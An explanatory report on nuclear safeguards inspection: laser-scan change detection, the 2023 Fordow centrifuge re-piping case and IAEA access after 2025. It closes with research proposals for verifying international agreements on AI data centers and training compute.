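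The software aligns each scan directly with the reference model, so errors do not build up as the inspector walks. Errors do build up when the system maps an unknown space, because it aligns each scan with the previous one. If each alignment adds a random error of 1 millimetre, the 7,200 alignments in a ten-minute walk produce a typical total error of about 85 millimetres. When the inspector passes the same place twice, the software can correct most of this drift by spreading the discrepancy over the route. If inspectors compared an uncorrected map with an old scan, walls would seem to have moved.

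Real changes can disturb the alignment too. Suppose a tenth of the points lie on a surface that has moved 100 millimetres, and the software gives every point equal weight. The best fit shifts the whole scan by 10 millimetres, so the unchanged walls look 10 millimetres out of place and the moved surface appears to have moved only 90. Software usually limits this effect by ignoring pairs of matched points that are too far apart. The system in the patent can also match each scan with earlier scans from the same walk, which helps it keep track of its position when the surroundings no longer match the reference well.

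### From distances to a coloured map

Once both records are in the same coordinates, the software calculates the distance *d* from each new point *p* to the closest point *q* in the reference model *M*:

*d(p) = min ‖p − q‖, over all q in M*

If *d* is larger than a chosen threshold, the point has no counterpart in the old record and the software classes it as a change. To do this while the inspector is walking, the software prepares the reference in advance by dividing the space into small cells and storing, for each cell close to a surface, which patch of surface is nearest. It then looks up one cell for each new point, which is far quicker than searching the whole model.

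The tablet shows the reference scan in grey, matching points in green and changed points in red. In a tunnel image from Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, the rock walls are green and a fire door that builders installed after the reference scan is red. The door was easy to detect because it is a large object in an open space and nobody was trying to hide it.

Inspectors see the result immediately, so they can go up to a red patch, photograph it and ask the operator about it before leaving. At Rokkasho, inspectors did the analysis afterwards in their office. The 2018 software can also repeat the comparison after a visit, a feature the developers added for the Finnish repository so that inspectors could review the data later.

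A red patch only means that the shape is different. The inspector has to find out whether it is a ventilation duct that Posiva declared, a parked vehicle, a fresh layer of sprayed concrete, or something Posiva should have reported and did not. The earlier system that Jung and colleagues describe can log the position and size of each change above the threshold, so at the next visit inspectors can recognise changes they have already explained. The software can delete the trails of points left by people walking past, because the same spot is empty in the next scan, but it cannot delete a vehicle that stays parked during the scan.

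The inspector's task gets harder as the number of harmless changes grows. A Joint Research Centre paper, *The Application of 3D Laser Scanning Techniques for the Efficient Safeguarding* of uranium stores, discusses the method for large facilities it calls "fairly static". A finished tunnel is also fairly static, but a data hall changes constantly as technicians replace parts.

### How small a change the comparison can detect

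The threshold has to be larger than the differences that errors alone produce. Part of the error is noise: repeated measurements of the same spot give slightly different distances. The noise depends on the instrument, the surroundings and the target, since a dark or wet surface returns less light than a pale, dry one. EURAMET, the association of European measurement institutes, describes a project that will build software copies of three laser scanning systems to estimate how much each factor contributes. The rest of the error comes mainly from the alignment.

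To see how these combine, assume that the noise in each of two static scans has a standard deviation of 2 millimetres and that the alignment is off by 5 millimetres. The noise in one scan is independent of the noise in the other, so together they have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 millimetres. A common rule is to allow for three standard deviations, which random errors exceed only about 0.3 percent of the time. The alignment error is different because it shifts a whole wall the same way, so it has to be added in full:

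*smallest reliable change = 3 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²) + a = 8.5 + 5 = 13.5 mm*

Here *σ₁* and *σ₂* are the noise in the two scans, and *a* is the alignment error, assumed to be at most 5 millimetres. If 5 millimetres is only a typical error, a more cautious inspector would combine all three as random errors and get 3 × √(2² + 2² + 5²), or about 17 millimetres.

The table applies the first formula to other cases. The inputs, in millimetres, are assumed for illustration and were not measured at Onkalo.

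| Case | Noise, old scan | Noise, new scan | Alignment error | Smallest reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two static scans | 2 | 2 | 5 | 13.5 |
| Two static scans, averaging 25 points per patch | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Two static scans, better aligned | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Static scan, then mobile scan | 2 | 20 | 10 | 70 |

Averaging neighbouring points reduces the noise but not the alignment error. With enough averaging, the alignment error limits how small a change can be detected, and a more precise scanner would help very little. Alignment errors can also vary across a room. If the software gets the scanner's direction wrong by 0.1 degrees, a wall 10 metres away appears 17 millimetres out of place and one 50 metres away appears 87 millimetres out.

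A 7-centimetre change is much smaller than a new tunnel, so the assumed mobile scanner would be adequate for a repository. In a process cell, it could miss a 5-centimetre pipe fixed flat against a wall.

Another limit arises because the software saves memory by merging all the reference points inside each small cube into one. If the remaining points form a square grid 10 millimetres apart, a new point on a wall that has not moved can be up to 7 millimetres from the nearest reference point. The threshold has to allow for that as well, unless the software measures the distance to the surface between the points.

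Jung and colleagues let the inspector set the threshold interactively. At Rokkasho the threshold was 1 centimetre or less. With the assumed static scans and the full 5 millimetres of alignment error, about 38,000 of every million points on an unmoved wall would turn red at a 1-centimetre threshold, compared with about 1,350 at 13.5 millimetres. Scattered red points are easy to ignore because a real object produces a connected patch, but many of them on a wall make small changes harder to spot.

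Raising the threshold makes real changes easier to miss. A surface that has moved exactly 13.5 millimetres would turn only about half red if the alignment were perfect, and about 4 percent red if the alignment error were in the opposite direction to the movement. Even with that error, nearly all of the surface would turn red if it had moved about 27 millimetres. So 13.5 millimetres is the smallest change that errors are unlikely to explain, but an inspector can count on seeing only changes of about 27 millimetres or more.

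### Changes the comparison misses

Jung and colleagues write that the scanner can detect "any structural change, even minor". This claim is too strong, even for changes well above the threshold.

The comparison can miss removed objects because the software starts from each new point and looks for a counterpart in the old record. If someone removes a pipe from in front of a wall, the new scan records the wall behind it. If the old scans had already recorded that part of the wall from another angle, every new point has a counterpart and the area stays green. To find the missing pipe, the software would have to start from each old point and look for it in the new scan. It would also have to check that the new beam passed through that spot, because otherwise everything hidden behind a parked vehicle would count as removed. At a repository, additions and excavations are more worrying than removals,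 and the comparison handles both. A new side tunnel, for example, produces points where there used to be solid rock, far from any old surface.

If a surface was hidden in the reference scan but is visible in the new one, the software marks it red even if nothing has changed. If a surface is hidden in the new scan, the software has no points to compare and shows nothing, which is easy to mistake for no change. An inspector therefore has to look for empty areas as well as red ones. The comparison could also miss a new chamber if the operator rebuilt the wall in its old position after digging. The new surface would have to match the old one to within the threshold, which would be difficult in rough rock but much easier with a flat concrete wall.

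Another risk comes from updating the reference. Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues note that inspectors can use the new scan, once the software has aligned it, to update the old map. If the threshold is 13.5 millimetres and an operator moves a partition 10 millimetres before each visit, no single comparison with the latest map will flag the change, even though the partition will have moved 50 millimetres after five moves. Inspectors can avoid this by also comparing every new scan with the first model.

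### Photographs and cheaper sensors

Photographs are much cheaper than scans, but two taken from slightly different places are hard to compare, a problem that the Idaho test avoided. A photograph records brightness and colour in each direction but no distances. When a camera moves sideways by a distance *b*, an object at a distance *Z* shifts in the image by *f × b / Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. If *f* is 3,000 and the second photograph is taken 5 centimetres to the side of the first, a pipe 2 metres away shifts by 75 pixels and a wall 4 metres away by 37.5, so software cannot line up both by moving the whole image. If the pipe itself had moved 1 centimetre, it would shift by only 15 pixels, which the error in the camera's position could easily hide.

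A scan avoids this because it measures distances directly, but it records only shape. A photograph can show a new label, a different model number or a warning light on equipment that has the same outline as before. The backpack's panoramic camera records images along with the scan, and the software can show each one at the place where the camera took it, so an inspector can look at what is inside a green area as well as a red one.

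Several laboratories have looked for cheaper ways to record 3D shapes. At the University of Tennessee, Hall and Duchene planned to run their off-the-shelf sensors with open-source software, and the result had to work in difficult industrial surroundings. Later, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Little, Brost and Wade (2018), in *Comparison of 3-d Capture Technologies for Safeguards Applications*, measured equipment like that in a nuclear facility with three kinds of instrument and compared the robustness, clarity and accuracy of the data:

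- a laser scanner;
- photogrammetry, which calculates shape from overlapping photographs;
- structured light, which projects a pattern onto an object and calculates the shape from the way the pattern bends.

Photogrammetry needs only a camera, but it depends on good light and on surfaces with enough visible detail to match between pictures, so it works poorly on a plain white wall. Structured light works well at close range but loses accuracy with distance, so it suits a single machine better than a tunnel.

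Sandia's researchers also wanted a device that an inspector could carry all day. *Eyes On the Ground* (Little, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) describes the idea of a mobile device with a camera and a hand-held 3D scanner, which would log the data an inspector collects and send the results to colleagues at the IAEA.

Laser scanners have drawbacks besides price. Nuclear Engineering International points out that many are too large for narrow openings, and that their fans and cooling fins trap contamination. A contaminated scanner may never leave the building, so operators sometimes prefer a cheaper robot sensor that they can afford to lose.

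Sequeira, Lavietes and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre and the IAEA expected the technology to spread further. In *3D technologies for Nuclear Safeguards applications* (2018), they foresaw drones that would scan a facility automatically and augmented reality that would overlay information on an inspector's view of the room. They also suggested continuous 3D imaging, which could supplement or replace ordinary surveillance cameras, and precise scans of dry spent-fuel stores to confirm that the containers had not moved between inspections.

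More recent work on automatic image comparison deals with surveillance cameras. *Publications*, a list from ESARDA, the European association for safeguards research, includes *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* and *FatCat*, which is about reviewing surveillance images with AI models that handle several kinds of data. A surveillance camera stays in one place, so the software has to correct only for lighting and movement, not for a change of viewpoint. The camera also keeps recording after the inspectors leave, whereas a scan records only the day of the visit.

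## Fordow, January 2023: a change made hours after an inspection

On 16 January 2023, IAEA inspectors made an unannounced inspection of Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Later that day, Iran altered the connection between two groups of centrifuges there. The inspectors discovered the change during another unannounced inspection five days later. The main source is the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), a two-page report by the agency's Director General to its Board of Governors.

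### How pipework sets the enrichment level

Enrichment plants use uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when warmed. A centrifuge spins the gas very fast, and the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall. Two streams leave the machine, one slightly richer in uranium-235 than the gas that went in and one slightly poorer. In a cascade, centrifuges that process the same gas in parallel form a stage, and pipes carry the richer stream to the next stage and the poorer stream back to the previous one.

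Each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to the remaining uranium by roughly the same factor, *g*. If *x₀* is the fraction of uranium-235 in the feed, the fraction *xₙ* after *n* stages follows from

*xₙ / (1 − xₙ) = gⁿ × x₀ / (1 − x₀)*

*Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014), a set of teaching slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, models a cascade of 164 centrifuges like those at Natanz, Iran's larger enrichment plant. Each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by *g*, which is about 1.31 in this model. Six stages multiply the ratio by 1.31⁶, or about 5, which enriches natural uranium from 0.72 to 3.5 percent uranium-235. The feed stage needs 49 machines and the top stage only 4, because less gas reaches each higher stage.

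Now take two such cascades and feed them with uranium already enriched to 5 percent. If they run separately, each multiplies the ratio by 5 and produces uranium at about 21 percent. If a pipe carries the product of the first into the second, the ratio goes up by 25 and the result is about 57 percent. The plant has the same 328 machines in both cases. (The figures are only illustrative, since Fordow's centrifuges are a different model and Iran's exact layout is not public.)

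The number of machines mainly determines how much the plant can produce. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By Boyer's calculation, it takes about 5,360 of these units to make 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent from natural uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Starting from uranium at 54 percent takes only 156 units, or 3 percent of the work. Fordow's declared product, at up to 60 percent, was already past that point.

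### What Iran declared and what the inspectors found

The two cascades at Fordow each contain 166 Iranian IR-6 centrifuges. Iran had run them separately until November 2022, when it sent the IAEA an updated DIQ describing how it would operate them as one interconnected set to produce uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. On 22 November inspectors confirmed that Iran was running them this way, with feed enriched to up to 5 percent. One cascade also had modified sub-headers, the smaller pipes that link its centrifuges, which would make that cascade easier to reconfigure. Three days later the IAEA told Iran it intended to inspect Fordow more often and more intensively.

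At the unannounced inspection on 21 January 2023, the cascades were still enriching uranium from up to 5 percent to up to 60 percent. But inspectors found that the connection between the cascades was "substantially different" from the one in Iran's latest design information questionnaire (DIQ). Iran then told them it had made the change on 16 January, after their previous visit.

The feed and product matched the declaration, so checks on the uranium alone might well have missed the change. The IAEA did not explain how its inspectors noticed it. SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog warns on covert Iran centrifuge changes* (2023), an AFP news report, pointed out that the agency also did not specify what Iran had changed. A new pipe would show up in a laser scan if it were large enough. A change in a valve's position would be much harder to detect, because it would hardly alter the shape of the equipment.

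The date of the switch comes from Iran's own account. If inspectors checked the connection on 16 January, their evidence shows only that Iran changed it at some point in the next five days. The timing looks deliberate, since an operator who wanted the longest possible time before the next visit would make the change right after an inspection. However, Iran left the change in place even though inspectors could return at any time, and it volunteered a date that made it look worse. The IAEA's report gives no reason for the switch, so the evidence does not settle whether Iran was trying to hide it. If Iran had restored the old connection before 21 January, the inspectors might have found nothing.

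### The legal dispute and the new declaration

On 23 January the IAEA wrote to Iran that failing to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45 of Iran's safeguards agreement. The agency reads the article as requiring a state to report any change to a plant's design or way of operating before making it, and early enough for the IAEA to adjust its procedures. Iran had already declared the machines, the enrichment level and that the cascades were connected, but not this particular way of connecting them. The Director General nevertheless called the switch to it a substantial change in the design information. On this reading, the way an operator connects equipment is part of the design, even if the equipment stays the same.

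Iran had already stopped implementing modified Code 3.1, the stricter rule on early notice, but this gave it no obvious defence because Article 45 is part of the safeguards agreement itself, not the Subsidiary Arrangements that contain Code 3.1.

Iran supplied an updated DIQ on 25 January, and inspectors examined it and carried out a DIV at the plant the same day. Nine days after the switch, the IAEA again had an accurate description of Fordow. The new connection was now the declared one, against which inspectors would compare the plant at later visits. Iran kept its change but faced a critical report to the Board and closer inspection.

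By 1 February the IAEA had increased the frequency and intensity of its checks at Fordow. It had been discussing closer inspection with Iran since November, so the increase was not purely a response to the events of January. The agency still wanted other measures, which it did not name, and was negotiating them with Iran. The Director General's main complaint was that changes made without notice undermine the agency's ability to adapt its inspections to the plant. For example, if inspectors measure enrichment at a particular pipe, a new connection could route the gas around it.

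### Unannounced access to cascade halls

Countries with commercial centrifuge plants had debated a similar problem decades earlier. The IAEA wanted to enter the cascade halls because an operator would re-pipe the machines there. The owners wanted to keep inspectors out because the centrifuges were industrial secrets that could help other states build a bomb. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), which uses documents released by the American, British and German governments, reports that such disagreements delayed a common approach for more than a decade.

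In November 1980, six countries with gas centrifuge technology joined the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which ran a joint enrichment venture, often failed to agree on a common position. By late 1981 the British and the Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo. The project ended after two and a half years. It concluded that the best solution was limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors enter the cascade hall a few times a year on dates the operator cannot predict (Menzel, 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*).

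*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), an American contribution to the project, shows why the inspectors had to enter the cascade hall themselves. It considered 290 combinations of technique, location and purpose for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, and narrowed them to ten candidate strategies. One idea was to have plant staff carry the inspectors' sealed instruments through the hall while the inspectors waited outside, but this was technically the hardest to implement and perhaps impracticable. Radiation detectors could help to find highly enriched uranium, but for checking the design and the reported operating conditions, the only technique rated as useful was looking at how the equipment was connected. These were the early judgments of a small group, but Fordow supports them, because the uranium there showed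 no sign of the change.

Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, report that the IAEA typically asks to enter the hall within two hours of telling the national authorities, and does this 4 to 14 times a year. Boyer also gives two hours, but 4 to 12 visits a year for plants with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes of separative work (a tonne is 1,000 of the units used above). Some of the difference may come from plant size. In some countries inspectors are not allowed to arrive at night, at weekends or on holidays, which makes the visits easier to predict.

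Inside the hall, inspectors check for:

- feed or withdrawal equipment that the operator has not reported;
- cascades that the operator has joined in series;
- extra valves or points where someone could draw off gas;
- signs of highly enriched uranium, which they look for by measuring radiation from the pipes and taking swipe samples.

The IAEA's 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* gives the purpose of the visits as making these measurements and detecting changes to the configuration and additions such as new valves. Inspectors compare the pipes with albums of reference photographs, which stay at the plant in an enclosure sealed jointly by the IAEA and the national authorities. They make the comparison by eye, as inspectors did with Polaroids at Rokkasho.

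To protect secrets, the operator may set a fixed route through the hall or cover sensitive equipment, and inspectors do not need to see inside the centrifuges. The national authorities generally do not permit surveillance cameras there, so the IAEA does not watch the pipes between visits and relies on the operator not knowing when the next visit will be. The guide also recommends that designers keep pipes visible and easy to trace. It says that pipework that can be reconfigured may help the operator but makes the configuration harder to verify. The modified sub-headers at Fordow are an example of such pipework.

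### Whether the visits come often enough

Four visits a year are about three months apart on average, and 14 are 26 days apart. At Fordow, only five days passed between visits, so the inspectors found the change much sooner than they would have under the usual commercial schedule. The IAEA aims to detect, within a month, the production of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, concluded that unannounced inspections can serve this purpose only if the operator needs about 20 to 30 days to make that amount, which they considered probable only in small plants. By a rough calculation, a plant that delivers 500,000 units a year would need about four days to produce the 5,360 units required for one bomb's worth. The largest plant in their study delivers 9 million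 units a year and could do the same work in about five hours, or in about two days with a tenth of its machines. Re-piping the cascades and waiting for the gas to work its way through them would add time, but the total could still be much shorter than the interval between two visits.

They proposed installing instruments that measure flows and enrichment continuously, and using 4 to 7 unannounced visits a year partly to check that nobody had tampered with the instruments. Georges Besse II, a large French enrichment plant, has since adopted a version of this idea. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis of Operational Data* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes how scales at the feed and withdrawal stations send the weight of each uranium cylinder every ten minutes to a server that the inspectors control. Software calculates the enrichment of the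 product and checks whether the uranium going in matches the uranium coming out. If an operator connected an undeclared cylinder, its falling weight would produce an imbalance.

The IAEA began using this approach in November 2020. It dropped the monthly inspections and cut its own inspection days by 60 percent, but kept the unannounced visits, including the walk through the cascade hall. Euratom kept its inspection effort the same, so some of the saving depended on a second inspectorate. Vial and colleagues work for the inspectorates and the French authorities that developed the system, so their favourable verdict is not independent.

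The software would be good at detecting production above the declared enrichment or from undeclared feed, but it might not have detected the change at Fordow. Iran had declared enrichment to 60 percent and was producing at up to 60 percent, so the uranium balance could have looked normal unless the flow rates had also changed. Inspectors would still have had to look at the pipes to find that the same machines were connected differently.

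### Fordow since June 2025

The inspectors could correct their record of Fordow in 2023 because they could go back. They lost that access in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September 2025 the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran but barred from US-bombed sites* (Massoud, 2025) reported the following month that they had yet to implement it. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said that inspectors were working elsewhere in Iran but could not enter the three bombed sites. Iran cited security reasons. Grossi also said that the agency saw no sign of substantive work at the sites. However, inspectors can learn little from outside about pipes in an underground hall.

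A second war began on 28 February 2026, and more strikes hit nuclear facilities. In November 2026 Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, an AFP report on a confidential IAEA document, reported that inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September but had no access to Iran's other facilities. The IAEA wrote that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material, and asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return. Its Board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance in September. Iran denies seeking a bomb. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly treats the IAEA's inability to rule out diversion as a failure of verification, not as evidence of diversion.

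By then the IAEA had been without access to Fordow for about 17 months, compared with the five days in which its inspectors had missed a change in 2023. Its older record of the plant still describes what was there before the bombing, but each part of it is now useful in a different way:

- **Halls and tunnels.** Inspectors could compare the surviving spaces with the old dimensions. If they scanned the plant, bomb damage and repairs would probably turn much of the comparison red, and a deliberate alteration would be hard to pick out.
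- **Centrifuges.** The old record could serve as a list of machines to account for. A missing centrifuge might be crushed, buried or running somewhere else, and the record alone could not tell inspectors which.
- **Pipework.** The old configuration tells them almost nothing about the present one, since Iran had shown that it could change the connection in a few hours.
- **Enriched uranium.** The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. That estimate covers the whole country, and the agency does not know how much is left or where it is.

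If inspectors return, they will therefore need to do something close to an initial DIV. Iran would have to submit a new DIQ for whatever is still at Fordow, and the inspectors would have to check all of it, not just a selection of objectives as in an ordinary periodic visit. This would give later visits a new baseline, but it could not show what happened during the months without access. To investigate that period, the IAEA would need other evidence, such as Iran's operating records, uranium measurements, swipe samples and satellite images, and some of the gap might stay unexplained.

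The enrichment plant at Isfahan is a harder case because inspectors have never recorded a baseline for it. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites* (Weiss, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or condition in November 2026. Diplomats suspected that it was in the tunnels under Isfahan. Libnanews adds that the IAEA was still waiting for the plant's plans. Inspectors who eventually get in could verify the plant as they find it, but without a baseline they could not tell whether Iran had changed it since June 2025.

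## Proposals for inspecting AI data centers

At Fordow, inspectors could show that Iran had changed the plant because Iran had already declared how it connected the centrifuges. Inspectors at a data center would need a similar declaration to compare the building with. The most detailed plans for inspecting data centers come from researchers, and no government has adopted any of them. These researchers agree that owners should declare their accelerators and let outsiders check. They pay less attention to the building and how inspectors would detect changes to it.

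### Hidden rooms

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest scheme. This RAND working paper, which had not yet gone through formal peer review, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. Under the scheme, any organisation that owned or used thousands of high-end accelerators would declare its clusters and what it does with them. The declaration of use would cover the trained models, the data and the code. The inspecting body could be a government office or an independent organisation, and the parties would choose how often it checks.

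Inspectors would have to establish that the declared work took place and complied with the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that nobody had an undeclared cluster. An undeclared cluster could be in a secret building or in a closed-off part of a data center that inspectors already know about. For the second case, Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing DIV from the IAEA. Inspectors would visit during construction and check that the building has no hidden rooms.

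They put this among 15 supplementary mechanisms, which in their view either cover too little or leave a determined state an obvious way to evade them. The low ranking is supported by their general argument that a cheating state will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught. If it can put a secret cluster in a warehouse elsewhere, a thorough search of the declared site won't stop it.

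As described, the design check would detect only hidden rooms. An operator could add racks to a declared hall without moving any walls, and inspectors would need other ways to notice. For this, the scheme relies on power sensors, devices that record traffic between accelerators, and checks on random samples of accelerators from manufacture to destruction. Many of these devices have not yet been built or properly tested.

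### Counting accelerators

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose starting with a register of accelerators. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Countries would report where their AI data centers are, who owns the accelerators and how many there are, and international inspectors would check a random sample on site. A separate register could cover every data center that draws more than 1 megawatt, enough to power about 1,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. It would include thousands of sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher and Thiergart do not specify how often inspectors would visit, but they would add cameras and joint control of the entrances if routine visits were too rare to catch someone moving accelerators.

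Inspectors could also compare a site's actual power draw with what its declared accelerators should use, though they would still have to examine the racks in person. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. If the inspectors' estimate for such a site were 5 percent too high, the operator could hide another 6.5 megawatts, enough for 5,000 more accelerators. Scher and Thiergart worry about clusters of that size because a state could link twenty of them over long distances for one large training run. They also warn that the comparison becomes difficult where a site mixes old and new accelerators, or AI and ordinary computing.

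They argue that inspectors should track accelerators more than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, while AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-center power in the 2024 estimate they cite. If tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would have almost no need for re-verification visits to look for added racks, because the register would already account for every accelerator. But the register would not show how the operator had connected them.

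### A limit built into the cables

To control the connections, Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into pods of about 128 accelerators, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to everything else. A pod could still run a finished model, because only text has to pass in and out. Pods would be nearly useless for a large training run, because they would have to exchange corrections to the model's parameters repeatedly.

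The calculation uses Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. In the simplest form of shared training, each pod sends one correction per parameter at every step. At two bytes each, that is 810 gigabytes. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the link has to carry about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. When the pod is only running the model, it reads about 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second at 17 bits each, which is 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much link capacity.

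Newer methods of distributed training greatly reduce that gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating state could send 100 times less data at each exchange and exchange data 100 times less often. The pod would then need only 13.1 megabytes a second for training, about 150 times what it needs for running the model. They want the limit to make training 100 times slower, which by simple division requires a limit of about 131 kilobytes a second. That is only about 1.5 times what running the model needs, so a modest further improvement in training methods could remove the margin. They call their figures illustrative and the adjustment for distributed training rough.

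The limit would depend on special network equipment with a slow and a fast setting, visible to an inspector. Cameras and regular visits at random times would reveal changes. The pod might also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals, since a hidden transmitter as fast as a good mobile phone could carry enough data for a distributed training run. Loading a new model over the slow link would take a very long time, so Scher and Thiergart would allow the fast setting at intervals, such as once every 48 hours. An inspector who found the equipment on the fast setting could not tell by looking whether the operator was loading a model or training one.

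This proposal is the closest to what the IAEA was checking at Fordow, because the operator would declare how it connects its machines as well as how many it has. It also has the same weakness, since an operator can change cables and switch settings far more quickly than walls or transformers. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a government could easily abandon the limits.

### Inspectors on site

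In November 2025 the institute's researchers published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models trained in 2025 already exceeded. Before a run above 10²² operations, the state would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computing needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

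This draft would give inspectors the most access. They would at first have ongoing physical access to the accelerators, and the coalition's governing council could also approve challenge inspections of suspect sites. The draft also covers later changes, at least to the training procedure. Coalition staff would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and the operator would report each one it made. This resembles the duty to update a DIQ, but it applies to software.

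Nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. If 35 percent of that goes into useful work, they would need about three weeks to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations and nearly six years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. The owner of a legal cluster could therefore do a reportable run without inspectors nearby but would struggle to complete a banned one.

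Accelerators count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a job. Suppose a company has 16 H100s in each of two buildings in different cities, connected by a slow line and doing separate work. Neither group is over the limit. If the company installs a line faster than 25 gigabits a second between them, it has a cluster of 32, even though it has bought no accelerators and the inside of each building looks the same.

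The low threshold also means that inspectors would have to find smaller changes. For Baker and colleagues, a violation involves thousands of accelerators, which would fill a large part of a hall. Under the draft treaty, a single rack of 72 modern accelerators would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty and propose building up to it in stages.

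In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes starting with national regulators. Companies would notify the government of large data centers and training runs, and auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the accelerators are used. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen accelerators, and a late answer might mean that the accelerator was busy with an undeclared run. Later, regulators would visit to check that nobody had tampered with the accelerators and that the site matched its usage reports. An international agency modelled on the IAEA could eventually try out its own inspections. Belfield gives no fixed schedule for any of the visits.

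### A design questionnaire for a data center

A form like the DIQ would give inspectors a description of the building that they could check by walking through it. The table is a draft of what the form might contain, based on the parts of a data center.

| Declared item | Does it limit training capacity? | What a visitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | Only through the space it leaves for racks | Walls, doors and room sizes, by eye, tape measure or laser scan |
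| Rack positions | Yes, together with the number of accelerators per rack | The number of racks, but not their contents unless someone opens them |
| Installed power | Yes, as an upper limit | Transformers, switchgear and their rating plates; actual use needs a meter |
| Cooling | Yes, as an upper limit | Chillers, pumps and cooling towers; actual flow needs instruments |
| Accelerator count and type | Yes, they set the peak rate of calculation | Very little from the aisle; a technician has to open the servers, and labels can be false |
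| Fabric layout | Yes, it limits how many accelerators can usefully share one run | Switches and cable routes, but not the settings in the switches' software |

The items are more useful together than separately. The number of accelerators that a hall can hold, *N*, is the smallest of three limits:

*N = min(P / p, H / p, s × k)*

Here *P* is the power available to the racks, *H* is the heat the cooling can remove, *p* is the power each accelerator and its share of the server use, *s* is the number of rack positions, and *k* is the number of accelerators per rack.

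Suppose a hall has 20 megawatts of power, 15 megawatts of cooling and 400 rack positions, and each rack holds 32 accelerators that use 1.3 kilowatts each. The power would support about 15,400 accelerators, the cooling about 11,500 and the rack positions 12,800. If the operator declares 320 racks with 10,240 accelerators, it could fill 40 more positions without changing the building. Filling the last 40 would take about 1.6 megawatts of extra cooling, which would probably require new outdoor equipment.

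Inspectors could therefore work out before a visit which changes need only new racks and which also need construction. The calculation depends on the operator declaring its cooling honestly, including any backup units. Swapping in faster accelerators that draw the same power would not alter any of the three limits, so inspectors would still have to check the accelerator type.

Accelerator type is the hardest item to check. Scher and Thiergart note that an ordinary serial number is easy to fake, and they want each accelerator to prove its identity with a secret code inside the chip. Many accelerators already have some such feature, but it is unclear whether these would withstand an attack by a state.

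The counterpart of the essential equipment list should include the transformers and main switchgear, the cooling plant, and the switches and cables that connect one hall with another. Changing any of these takes planning, so it is reasonable to require advance notice. The list should also include the accelerators, even though they do not fit the IAEA's tests well, because they do the training.

Reporting every failed accelerator in advance would be impractical. The operator could instead declare a total for each hall and the models in use, then give notice before it introduces a new model or exceeds the total by more than an agreed margin. In the example, a margin of 1 percent would be about 100 accelerators, or three racks. A wider margin would simplify routine repairs but let an operator add more accelerators without notice. New links between halls should require notice whatever their size.

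### Keeping the operator's secrets

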